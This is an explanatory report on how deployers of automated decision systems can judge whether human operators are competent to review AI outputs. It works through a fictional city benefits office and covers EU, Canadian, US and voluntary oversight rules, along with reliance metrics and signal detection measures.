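# Assessing whether human operators are competent to make decisions with AI

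## What it means for a human operator to be competent

Public agencies, hospitals, police forces and employers use software to help make decisions about people, such as whether a family gets a benefit, whether a scan shows a tumour, or which applicant gets an interview. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision or recommends one to a human who makes the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which sets rules for federal departments, covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives as one example a system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer.

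An impact assessment is a documented examination, before and sometimes during use, of the harm a system may do and the safeguards against it. Often the main safeguard is a person. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use and employs or directs the people who work with it. The operator is one of those people, who uses or reviews the system's output in individual cases and can accept or reject it. The EU's AI Act uses "operator" differently. Its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, give "deployer" much the same meaning as here, but "operator" covers providers, manufacturers, importers, distributors and deployers. It therefore refers to the businesses and public bodies around a system rather than the individual employees who use it.

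In an invented example, a city's benefits office receives claims for help with rent. Software compares each claim with tax and tenancy records and marks it suspect or sound. A caseworker opens the file, sees the mark, reads as much of the claim as she thinks she needs to, and either pays the claim or holds it for investigation. The city is the deployer and the caseworker is the operator. Wrongly marking a claim suspect can delay rent money for a family that declared everything correctly, and wrongly marking one sound can lead the office to pay money that it later demands back from someone who has spent it. Before buying the software, the city ran a system test (a test of the software alone) on 1,000 old claims whose right answers it already knew. The software marked 900 correctly.

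That result describes only the software. The caseworker will make the decisions, and the city has no comparable figure for her. What further evidence would the city need?

### Deciding every case, or watching and stepping in

What makes an operator competent depends first on her job. In the office as described, no claim moves until she decides. The city could instead let the software pay sound claims and hold suspect ones by itself, while a supervisor watches a screen and can reverse a decision or stop the system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls the person in the first arrangement a gate and the person in the second a switch; the more common names are human "in the loop" and human "on the loop". The paper distinguishes them by whether a decision would be made if the person did nothing. If she must sign off on each decision, she is a gate, even if signing off has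 become routine. If the software gives her ten minutes to object and then goes ahead, she is a switch.

The two jobs call for different abilities. The caseworker has to judge the claim in front of her. The supervisor has to stay alert through long stretches when she doesn't need to act, and notice patterns that can't be seen in any single file, such as a sudden doubling of holds in one district. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are poorly suited to prolonged passive monitoring.

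A gate is not always the safer choice. Someone who clicks "approve" on every claim without thinking is a necessary part of the process but, as Baum and Laux argue, oversees nothing. One person can hold both jobs, such as a caseworker who decides claims and is also supposed to report when the marks start going wrong. This is hard because she has to stay critical of a process she runs herself. One remedy Baum and Laux propose is to have a second person, outside the daily work, review the overall pattern of decisions.

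### The parts of competence

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a working definition of competence at a task, which is roughly knowing what to do and being able to do it. A competent operator has demonstrated the ability to make good decisions with a particular AI system in a particular job. A caseworker who worked well with last year's software may do badly with its replacement. In the benefits office, this ability has five parts.

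A caseworker who uses AI to check benefits claims needs to know the rules on benefits. Suppose a claimant's parents pay part of her rent. If the caseworker does not know whether that money counts as income, she cannot tell whether the claim was rightly marked "suspect", however well she understands the software. *Map*, a chapter of the AI risk playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of physicians, who contribute their knowledge of medicine and will probably not need to know data science as well. But it also recommends training operators in the known limitations of the system they use.

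The caseworker also has to know the software's limitations. If it relies on last year's tax record, for example, it will mark many seasonal workers as suspect even though they have declared this year's income correctly. Knowing such limitations is much narrower than AI literacy, the general knowledge and skills for understanding and using AI. A caseworker could pass a good course on AI without hearing about the tax records. Her knowledge of the software also goes out of date if the supplier changes the data source.

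A caseworker who knows where the software tends to fail still has to judge whether it was wrong to mark this fruit picker's claim, because some seasonal workers do under-declare their income. Gaube and colleagues divide such a task into steps: the relevant information has to be available, and the person has to notice it and then interpret it correctly. An employer's letter on page four might explain the gap in income, but the caseworker may never open that page, or she may take the letter as proof of a second, undeclared job. Either way she holds a claim that she should have paid, but the office would need to teach her something different in each case.

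A caseworker also has to act on her judgement. She can be quite sure that a mark is wrong and still leave it in place because rejecting it means more work or more exposure. Gaube and colleagues count willingness, which includes a person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility, as part of the capacity to intervene. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a well-meant rule requiring a written report for every override could weaken that willingness, because a caseworker who doubts that she can justify herself on paper may let a mark stand even when she thinks it is wrong.

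The last part is the skill to decide without the software. A caseworker needs it when the system is down for a week and claims keep arriving, but also on an ordinary day, because she has to form her own view of a claim to catch a wrong mark. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, argues that people keep this skill through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A better system could therefore make its reviewers less skilled. The article does not measure this effect, and how far it applies must depend on how an office divides the work. A caseworker is still practising if she reads every file in full, but if she only glances at the claims marked sound, she is losing her feel for what a sound claim looks like.

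Baum and Laux describe a subtler loss, which reading the files might not prevent. Over time, a system's outputs can shape how a person judges cases. In their example, an intensive care clinician's idea of a dangerous patient has come to follow the predictions of an early-warning system, so she draws on those predictions even when she overrules it. A caseworker in the same position would still reject some marks, but she would no longer be an independent check on them.

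### What competence needs in order to have effect

A caseworker can have all five parts of competence and still have no effect on decisions. Her workplace must also give her the authority to reject a mark, the time to read the file, the information behind the mark, and an interface that shows her this information and lets her enter a different decision.

According to Sterz and colleagues, human oversight works only if the person has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). They deliberately leave out competence, which in their view makes these conditions easier to meet but does not replace them. For example, even a well-trained person cannot stop a machine if the stop button is broken.

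Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the formal power to override the category. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the obstacles they faced: excessive workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and results that were hard to check against the individual case. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Only the lack of training and perhaps the lack of guidance concern competence, and better training would have done little for advisers whose managers prohibited overrides.

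Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) is harder to classify. It compared tax data with welfare recipients' reported income, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many approved them without proper review, under performance targets that prioritized quantity over accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, since the employees in theory had the power and understanding to override the system. But one could just as well call the targets a working condition. An employee's willingness to act depends partly on her and partly on what her employer rewards, so no definition will cleanly separate intentions from working conditions.

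Even so, an impact assessment has to try, because the remedies differ. If the city tests its caseworkers in a quiet room with an hour for each claim, it will learn something about their competence but very little about what they will do with sixty claims a day. The city also can't infer incompetence from office records alone. If the records show that caseworkers hardly ever reject a mark, they may lack the skill to spot wrong ones, but they may also have a manager like the ones in Poland, or have had very few wrong marks to reject.

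### Relying on the software too much or too little

In this field, reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. A caseworker relies on the software when she goes along with its mark, and she may do so even if she distrusts it, because the backlog leaves her no choice. The basic terms are fairly simple, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers on how people rely on AI advice, found that researchers still define and measure the central ideas in different ways.

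| | Caseworker accepts the mark | Caseworker rejects the mark |
|---|---|---|
| The mark is right | good decision | underreliance |
| The mark is wrong | overreliance | good decision |

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. This requires more than making many good decisions. If the software is right about nine times in ten, a caseworker who accepts its every mark will be right just as often, without having distinguished right advice from wrong. Raees and Papangelis describe such a person as merely complying with the system.

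Some researchers define overreliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts it only when a person first reaches the right answer alone, then sees wrong advice and switches to it. If the person and the AI agreed from the start, the study draws no conclusion about reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the same problem with counting agreement. A caseworker who holds a sound claim may have followed the AI's mark, or she may have made the same mistake on her own. The claimant's rent is late either way, but the office needs to know which happened. A caseworker who would have got the claim wrong anyway needs to learn the rules, whereas one who abandoned a correct judgement relied too much on the AI.

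An operator may have automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. Sterz and colleagues adopt an older description of it, in which people use the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This tendency differs from overreliance, which happens in a particular case, and either can occur without the other. For example, a caseworker without the bias will still accept wrong marks if she has only forty seconds per file. The bias is especially likely when a system works well, because operators can then reasonably turn their attention elsewhere, so it isn't a sign of laziness or stupidity. Months without a bad consequence can turn this inattention into what psychologists call learned carelessness.

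Overreliance on AI is common, and adding explanations to its advice does not reliably reduce this problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Suppose the city's caseworkers did about as well, and the office received 1,000 new claims like those in the system test, with 900 right marks and 100 wrong ones. One caseworker rejects 40 of the wrong marks, but also 60 of the right ones. She ends with 880 correct decisions, 20 fewer than if she had accepted everything. Her colleague rejects the same 40 wrong marks but only 10 right ones, and ends with 930. The system test result is the same for both. To tell them apart, the city's impact assessment would have to cover how each responds to right marks and to wrong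 ones. Anna Levitina, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024), proposed that impact assessments cover the human agents in a decision as well as the software. The assessments would set criteria for these people's competence, knowledge and moral character, and review their performance.

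## What impact assessments ask about operators today

Few deployers today have to do what Levitina proposed. Anyone can check this by reading the laws, standards and official templates for what a deployer must do about its operators, what it must write down, and whether somebody has to test how well operators decide. A legal text is good evidence that a duty exists, but it doesn't show that deployers fulfil it. Some of the most important duties don't apply yet.

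### Who answers for the caseworker under the AI Act

Suppose the city with the rent software is in the European Union. The AI Act classifies software as "high-risk" if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for benefits, or if it ranks job applicants. Having a person sign the final decision doesn't necessarily take an employer's software out of this class. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) describes draft guidance from the European Commission under which the classification depends on how much the system actually influences the outcome.

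The Act splits responsibility for the caseworker between two organisations. The provider, the company that developed the software, must design it for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

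Most of these duties concern the product. A supplier can provide a clear screen and a frank manual without knowing whether anyone in the city's office has opened the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause on awareness, concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The city, not the supplier, controls much of that context, including a caseworker's load of sixty claims a day.

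The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the city's own duty in one sentence. Deployers must assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and must give them the necessary support. Competence and training are listed separately, so on an ordinary reading, a caseworker who has taken the course but still can't recognise a wrong mark does not meet the requirement.

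But Article 26(2) sets no test of competence or minimum score, and it does not require the city to record how it judged each caseworker. The city has to decide for itself what competence is "necessary", at least until the Commission publishes guidelines. A 2026 amendment to the Act requires those guidelines to cover Article 26, but sets no deadline for this part. Technical standards don't define the necessary competence yet either. The Commission has now listed the first harmonised standard, meaning one that gives a company following it a presumption of compliance with part of the Act, but according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) it covers quality management at providers.

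### Why the softer duty on AI literacy leaves this one standing

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, added those guidelines and also rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures to support its development, but do not have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The lawmakers justified the change by saying that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

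The city is still responsible for what its caseworkers can do, because the disclaimer covers only the obligation in Article 4. That article requires an effort to develop general AI literacy among everyone who works with any AI system on the city's behalf, including a clerk who uses a chatbot to tidy up letters. Article 26(2) applies only to high-risk systems, and it requires the people whom the deployer puts in charge of overseeing them to have the necessary competence.

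The amendment did not change Article 26(2). The wording is the same in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated Act as of 27 July 2026. When the Commission proposed the softer Article 4 in 2025, its question-and-answer page already said that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would stay in place.

Article 4 has applied since February 2025, and its new wording since 27 July 2026. Article 26 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as benefits and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until Article 26 applies, the Act's only duty about what a caseworker knows is the weaker one in Article 4.

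The Act generally applies to systems already in use by those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer with an old hiring tool could therefore stay outside Article 26(2) indefinitely, as long as nobody significantly changes the tool's design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. If the city starts using its rent software this winter and the supplier never changes it much, more than three and a half years could pass before the Act requires competent caseworkers.

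### Describing oversight in the Article 27 assessment

The AI Act also has its own impact assessment, which covers effects on people's fundamental rights. *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision and its recitals, lists who must complete one before first using a high-risk system: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those who use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance.

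An ordinary company that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do an Article 27 assessment, although Article 26(2) will apply to its recruiters. A hospital often won't have to do one for its tumour-detection software either, because Article 27 covers the uses on the Act's list, not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product.

The city must carry out the assessment and describe in it the process in which it will use the software, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how it will implement human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs. Only the item on oversight clearly concerns the operators, and it requires "a description" of the measures, in line with the supplier's instructions. The city could write that a trained caseworker reviews every mark and has the power to reject it.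 This would count as a description and might be true, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the caseworker rejects forty out of every hundred wrong marks or four.

The recital that explains Article 27 suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations in the assessment. It doesn't mention operators, who probably know best how much time they spend on a file.

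The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, must provide a questionnaire for these assessments. A draft that follows the structure of Article 27 appeared on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the public can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the questionnaire is final, deployers will have to use it and notify their country's market surveillance authority of the results.

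Well-chosen questions could get much more information from the city than the sentence about a trained caseworker, such as how the office knows that its caseworkers catch errors. But the law would still only require the city to describe its oversight, so an office that had never measured anything could comply by saying so.

The 2026 amendment also lets the city refer to or copy from its data protection impact assessment where that assessment already covers a point. If the existing passage has only a line on human review, the same line can serve in both documents.

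### Competence as a way out of stricter rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The deployer must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. These requirements don't mention the competence of human reviewers. Their competence becomes relevant under Article 22, which gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects.

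A deployer can keep a decision outside Article 22 by having a person take part in it, but only if that person's involvement is meaningful. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The deployer should also record in its impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option further in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a computed credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

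If the city's caseworkers accept every mark without scrutiny, its decisions could legally count as automated even though a person makes them. A regulator who suspected this would need evidence of how caseworkers behave, such as how long they keep each file open. The guidelines don't prescribe a test that would provide this evidence in advance.

The GDPR may change. The half of the Digital Omnibus that would amend it was still under negotiation after the changes to the AI Act had become law (Neto Galvão and Le Quellenec, 2026, *Five Steps for Amended EU AI Act Compliance*). Arthur Cox reported that the Council, which represents the member governments, had agreed on its position by the end of November 2026.

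California's privacy regulator takes a similar approach in its regulations on automated decision-making technology, which took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the duties specific to it. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so those duties don't apply if a human is sufficiently involved. That person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

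Knowing how to interpret the output is part of competence, and this definition is more specific than anything in Article 26(2). But the business initially judges its own staff, and it has a motive to judge them favourably because it then doesn't have to notify people about the technology or, in many cases, offer them a way to opt out. The definition doesn't require it to test whether its recruiters or loan officers can interpret a score.

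### Canada's ladder and the American memorandum

The requirements in Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* depend on a system's potential impact. A federal department first completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The questions about people include whether they can override the system and whether the department will log overrides. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

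Training requirements increase with the level. Level I has none. Level II requires the department to have documentation on the system's design and functionality. Level III adds training courses that employees must complete, and level IV requires recurring courses and a means of verifying that employees have completed them. So even for systems with the gravest effects, such as those that could do irreversible harm, the department only has to verify completion, which it could do with a list of names and dates.

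US federal agencies have a stricter duty on paper. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. They must complete an impact assessment and ensure that the people who operate the AI have sufficient training, assessment and oversight to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be periodic and specific to the product.

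"Assessment" most naturally means that somebody assesses the operators, but the memorandum does not specify how. An agency could test its staff on a hundred old cases with known answers, or give them ten multiple-choice questions at the end of a video, and either would be an assessment. The memorandum also treats operator assessment as a separate practice from the impact assessment, so the impact assessment, which weighs the effects on the public, need not include the operators' results.

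*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the many other countries that already enforce requirements for human involvement similar to the EU's but less specific.

### Voluntary standards that mention proficiency

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, but its item MAP 3.4 addresses operator competence more directly than most of the binding texts do. Under this item, an organisation defines, assesses and documents processes for ensuring that operators and practitioners are proficient with the system's performance and trustworthiness. For the city, that would mean defining what a proficient caseworker can do, assessing whether its caseworker meets that standard, and recording the result.

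NIST's profile for generative AI, a supplement published in 2024, adds a recommendation under the same item to separate tests of human proficiency from tests of the AI's capabilities. The two are easy to confuse, as the city would if it cited its system test as proof that its review process works. The profile also recommends that organisations keep tracking the outcomes when people and generative AI work together, which is closer to what the city needs to know.

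How long this wording will last is uncertain. NIST is revising the framework, and plans to update the accompanying playbook once that is done.

In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were still drafting ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Unless a law or contract makes the guidance binding, organisations that deploy AI can decide how, or whether, to test their operators.

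### The checklist that includes tests

The most demanding official document is voluntary. In May 2026 the EDPS, the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which those institutions can use to examine their own oversight. Several of the other instruments also cover training, but the checklist is more specific about what the training should contain. Under the checklist, new users should learn how the system can fail and practise on scenarios built from known failures. When the software changes, the institution should re-examine its oversight arrangements, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

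It also recommends that an institution periodically test how well operators decide without the system's support, which would show the city how well its caseworkers perform unaided. Where operators have the authority to suspend a system or disregard its decisions, the institution should regularly inject anomalies, a form of planted error, and record how accurately and quickly the operators respond, but only when this won't harm individuals or the operators' own performance. The city could not, for instance, let a planted mark delay a real family's rent.

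The checklist also includes indicators for managers, such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. The detection rate is the share of errors an operator caught, and the office can calculate it only if it knows which marks were wrong. An override count is much easier to collect, but it doesn't separate good rejections from bad ones. In the earlier example, one caseworker overrode a hundred marks and made the results worse than the software's own, while her colleague overrode fifty and improved on them.

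Another item is a competency matrix, a table of the abilities each role requires. The EDPS explains it as the features an institution looks for when assessing candidates, so in practice it is a hiring specification. It would help the city decide what to test, but filling it in doesn't involve testing anyone.

The checklist sets no pass mark, so an institution whose operators catch a fifth of the injected anomalies can tick the same box as one whose operators catch nearly all of them. The EDPS describes it as a tool for self-assessment, not for establishing formal compliance, and its intended users do not include city governments. The document also gives a warning that applies however well operators do on a test. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, its design is at fault, and the institution should not put it into production until it has dealt with the risks.

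The table compares the instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | What it requires about operators | What the deployer must write down | Must anyone test performance? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | measures to support AI literacy | nothing specified | no | binding; softened in July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | a design that lets people understand, question and override the system | nothing; the duty is the provider's | not the deployer's staff | from December 2027 or August 2028 |
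| AI Act, Article 26(2) | competence, training, authority and support | nothing specified | no method or threshold | same dates; August 2030 at the latest for public authorities' existing systems |
| AI Act, Article 27 | none beyond the oversight measures | a description of those measures | no | from December 2027; questionnaire in draft |
| GDPR | competence and authority, if human involvement is to count | the degree and stage of involvement, according to guidelines | no | binding; amendments under negotiation |
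| Canada's directive | training that rises with impact level | an impact assessment; at level IV, proof that training was completed | no | binding on federal departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | sufficient training, assessment and oversight | an impact assessment, as a separate practice | some assessment, method left open | issued April 2025 for federal agencies |
| California's regulations | ability to interpret the output, if human involvement is to count | a risk assessment where the rules apply | no | in effect; some duties from January 2027 |
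| NIST framework, MAP 3.4 | defined processes for proficiency | those processes and their assessment | recommended | voluntary; under revision |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | guidance on human oversight | nothing compulsory | no duty | still in draft in 2025 |
| EDPS checklist | training, a competency matrix, realistic workloads | test results and oversight indicators | recommended, with and without the AI | voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions |

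### What a training record can prove

A training record is probably the easiest to produce of the documents these instruments call for. Suppose the city keeps one for each caseworker, and one caseworker's record shows that she attended a two-hour course on 3 March. The slides in the file cover the rules on income and the software's reliance on last year's tax record. If the training record is accurate, it establishes that she attended, what the course covered and when it took place.

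The value of a record of completed training depends on the duty in question. The amended Article 4 requires measures, and a course is a measure, so the record comes close to proving compliance. At level IV of the Canadian directive, the department has to verify that the training was completed, which the record shows directly. Article 26(2) lists competence and training as separate requirements. The record establishes that the caseworker has had training, but it is only weak evidence of competence.

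The support is weak because knowing the software's limitations is only one part of competence, and attending the course doesn't establish even that. She may have misunderstood the part about tax records, or understood it in March and forgotten it by October. A quiz at the end of the course would have revealed the misunderstanding if it included a question on tax records, but not whether she would still remember the answer in October, could judge the fruit picker's claim, or would act on her judgement.

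The record also goes out of date. Suppose that in June the supplier switches the software from annual tax data to monthly payroll data. Its marks on seasonal workers become more accurate, but it starts making a new kind of error about people who are paid in cash. The March course taught caseworkers to look for a mistake that the software no longer makes. Nobody could tell this from the training file without comparing its date and contents with the version of the software in use.

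Training records are much better at exposing faults in training than at proving competence. An assessor can find a defect without testing anyone if a caseworker has no record, the course predates the current version of the software, or the slides don't cover how the software fails. After an error has hurt a claimant, the same records help an investigator establish what the office had and hadn't told the caseworker.

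Records also become more useful once the city can compare them with results. If caseworkers who took the course reject no more wrong marks than similar colleagues still waiting for a place, the city has reason to doubt the course, even if its attendance records are complete.

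## How to measure the operator and the AI together

To compare caseworkers by their results, the city needs two figures for each of them. The acceptance rate, A, is the share of right marks that she accepts, and the detection rate, R, is the share of wrong marks that she rejects. The system test supplied only a, the accuracy of the software. For a yes-or-no decision, the three numbers together give the joint accuracy J, the share of final decisions that are correct:

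J = a × A + (1 − a) × R

The first term covers the claims where the software is right and she accepts its mark. The second covers the claims where the software is wrong and she rejects its mark. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. If the software suggested a benefit amount instead, she could replace one wrong figure with another, and the office would have to multiply the second term by the share of those rejections that end in the right figure.

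A system test can't predict J because it measures neither A nor R. The product that scores higher on the test may even be the worse choice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better final decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly.

### Three caseworkers and one program

Suppose three caseworkers, Nora, Ines and Vera, each decide 1,000 claims with the city's software, which marks 900 of them correctly. Nora accepts almost all of its marks. Ines distrusts the software and often rejects its marks. Vera rejects fewer than Ines, but a larger share of the marks she rejects are wrong.

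| | Acceptance rate (A) | Detection rate (R) | Right marks rejected | Wrong marks rejected | Override rate | Joint accuracy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 98% | 20% | 18 | 20 | 3.8% | 90.2% |
| Ines | 85% | 80% | 135 | 80 | 21.5% | 84.5% |
| Vera | 97% | 60% | 27 | 60 | 8.7% | 93.3% |

Ines catches four out of five wrong marks, far more than her colleagues, but the office would make fewer mistakes if it let the software decide alone. She also rejects some right marks, and because there are nine right marks for every wrong one, even a modest tendency to do this produces many errors.

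An operator improves on the AI when J is greater than a. Subtracting a × A from both sides gives the condition:

(1 − a) × R > a × (1 − A)

To improve on the software's decisions, Ines must correct more errors than she introduces. If the software is 90% accurate, its right marks are nine times as common as its wrong ones, so R, the share of wrong marks she catches, must be more than nine times the share of right marks she rejects. She rejects 15% of the right marks, so R would have to exceed 135%. She would therefore make the decisions worse even if she caught every wrong mark.

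At the same two rates, Ines would improve on any program that is less than about 84% accurate. With a program that is 70% accurate, she would raise accuracy to 83.5%, while Nora would raise it to only 74.6%. But Ines's rates might change with a less accurate program. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people relied too much on highly accurate automation and too little on less accurate automation. The city therefore can't measure its caseworkers' rates with one program and combine them in the formula with another program's accuracy.

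The override rate alone can't be used to rank operators. Vera has the best results, but her override rate lies between those of the other two. Her 87 rejections could have left her with anywhere from 81.3% correct decisions, if all the marks she rejected had been right, to 98.7%, if they had all been wrong. If she had picked the 87 claims at random, she could have expected about 83%.

One exception follows from the limits that Schoeffer and colleagues derive. If the office knows that about 100 marks in 1,000 are wrong, anyone who rejects more than 200 must reject more right marks than wrong ones. Ines's override rate of 21.5% is therefore enough to show that she makes the decisions worse, provided the software is as accurate on current claims as it was in the system test.

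Joint accuracy can hide important differences too. In a hypothetical case from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is 70% accurate, and people make 60% of decisions correctly with either of two kinds of explanation. With one kind, they reject every wrong recommendation but also more than half of the right ones, while with the other they reject none of the wrong ones. In a milder case, from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, without measurably changing how often people overrode wrong advice. A city that wants its caseworkers to guard against wrong marks needs to see A and R separately.

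### When one mistake costs more than the other

Joint accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose instead that leaving a wrong mark in place does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The operator then improves on the software if k × (1 − a) × R is greater than a × (1 − A). Ines meets this condition when k is above about 1.7, and she does better than Vera when k is above 5.4.

In the benefits office, however, no single value of k works, because the harm depends on whether the software marked the claim suspect or sound. A family loses its rent money if the caseworker accepts a wrong "suspect" mark or rejects a correct "sound" mark. Suppose the software marks 200 claims suspect, 60 of them wrongly, and 800 claims sound, 40 of them wrongly. Without a caseworker, it would hold 60 claims that the office should have paid and pay 40 that it should have held.

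If Ines has the same two rates for both marks, she leaves only 12 of the 60 wrong "suspect" marks in place. But she also rejects 15% of the 760 right "sound" marks, which holds up another 114 valid claims. That leaves 126 families waiting for money they are owed, more than twice as many as with the software alone, so her distrust of the software hurts claimants overall even though it looks like protection.

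It would protect them if she applied it only to the "suspect" marks and accepted every "sound" one. She would then wrongly hold 12 claims and wrongly pay 61, and her joint accuracy would be 92.7%. The city has to measure A and R separately for each mark to find out which of these two people it employs. It also has to decide how many wrongful payments it would tolerate to prevent one wrongful hold, which is a political choice that testing caseworkers cannot settle.

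### Skill at spotting errors and readiness to object

A caseworker might catch few wrong marks because she can't recognise them, or because she objects only when she is very sure. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* introduces the theory with the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour on a scan. The radiologist can report a tumour that is there (a hit), overlook it (a miss), report one that isn't there (a false alarm), or correctly report that there is none (a correct rejection).

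Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying the theory to people who check AI, with the AI's error as the signal. For the caseworker, a hit is rejecting a wrong mark and a false alarm is rejecting a right one. The term "correct rejection" is confusing here, because it means she rightly accepted the mark.

The theory assumes that every claim gives her some amount of evidence that the mark is wrong. Wrong marks give more of it on average, but there is an overlap, since some right marks look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She objects when the evidence passes her threshold. Her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for wrong marks and for right marks, measured in standard deviations. The usual measure of her threshold is called c:

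d′ = z(R) − z(1 − A)

c = −½ × [z(R) + z(1 − A)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means she can't tell wrong marks from right ones. The higher c is, the more evidence she wants before she objects. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas and methods for calculating d′ and c.

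For Nora, z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so her d′ is 1.21.

| | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) | Joint accuracy now | Joint accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 1.21 | 1.45 | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| Ines | 1.88 | 0.10 | 84.5% | 92.5% |
| Vera | 2.13 | 0.81 | 93.3% | 93.5% |

Ines has the worst results of the three, but she is much better than Nora at telling right marks from wrong ones. Her threshold for objecting is too low for software that is usually right. The best threshold depends on how common the signal is and on the costs and benefits of each outcome (*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, 2018). With one wrong mark in ten and equal costs, Ines should object only when the evidence in the file is at least nine times as likely with a wrong mark as with a right one. She would then catch about 41% of the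 wrong marks instead of 80%, reject fewer than 2% of the right ones, and be right 92.5% of the time.

A different threshold would barely help Nora. If her manager saw her low detection rate and told her to object more often, her decisions would get worse. She needs to learn what wrong marks look like, or she needs a screen that shows her more of the relevant evidence. Ines mainly needs to know how often the software is right.

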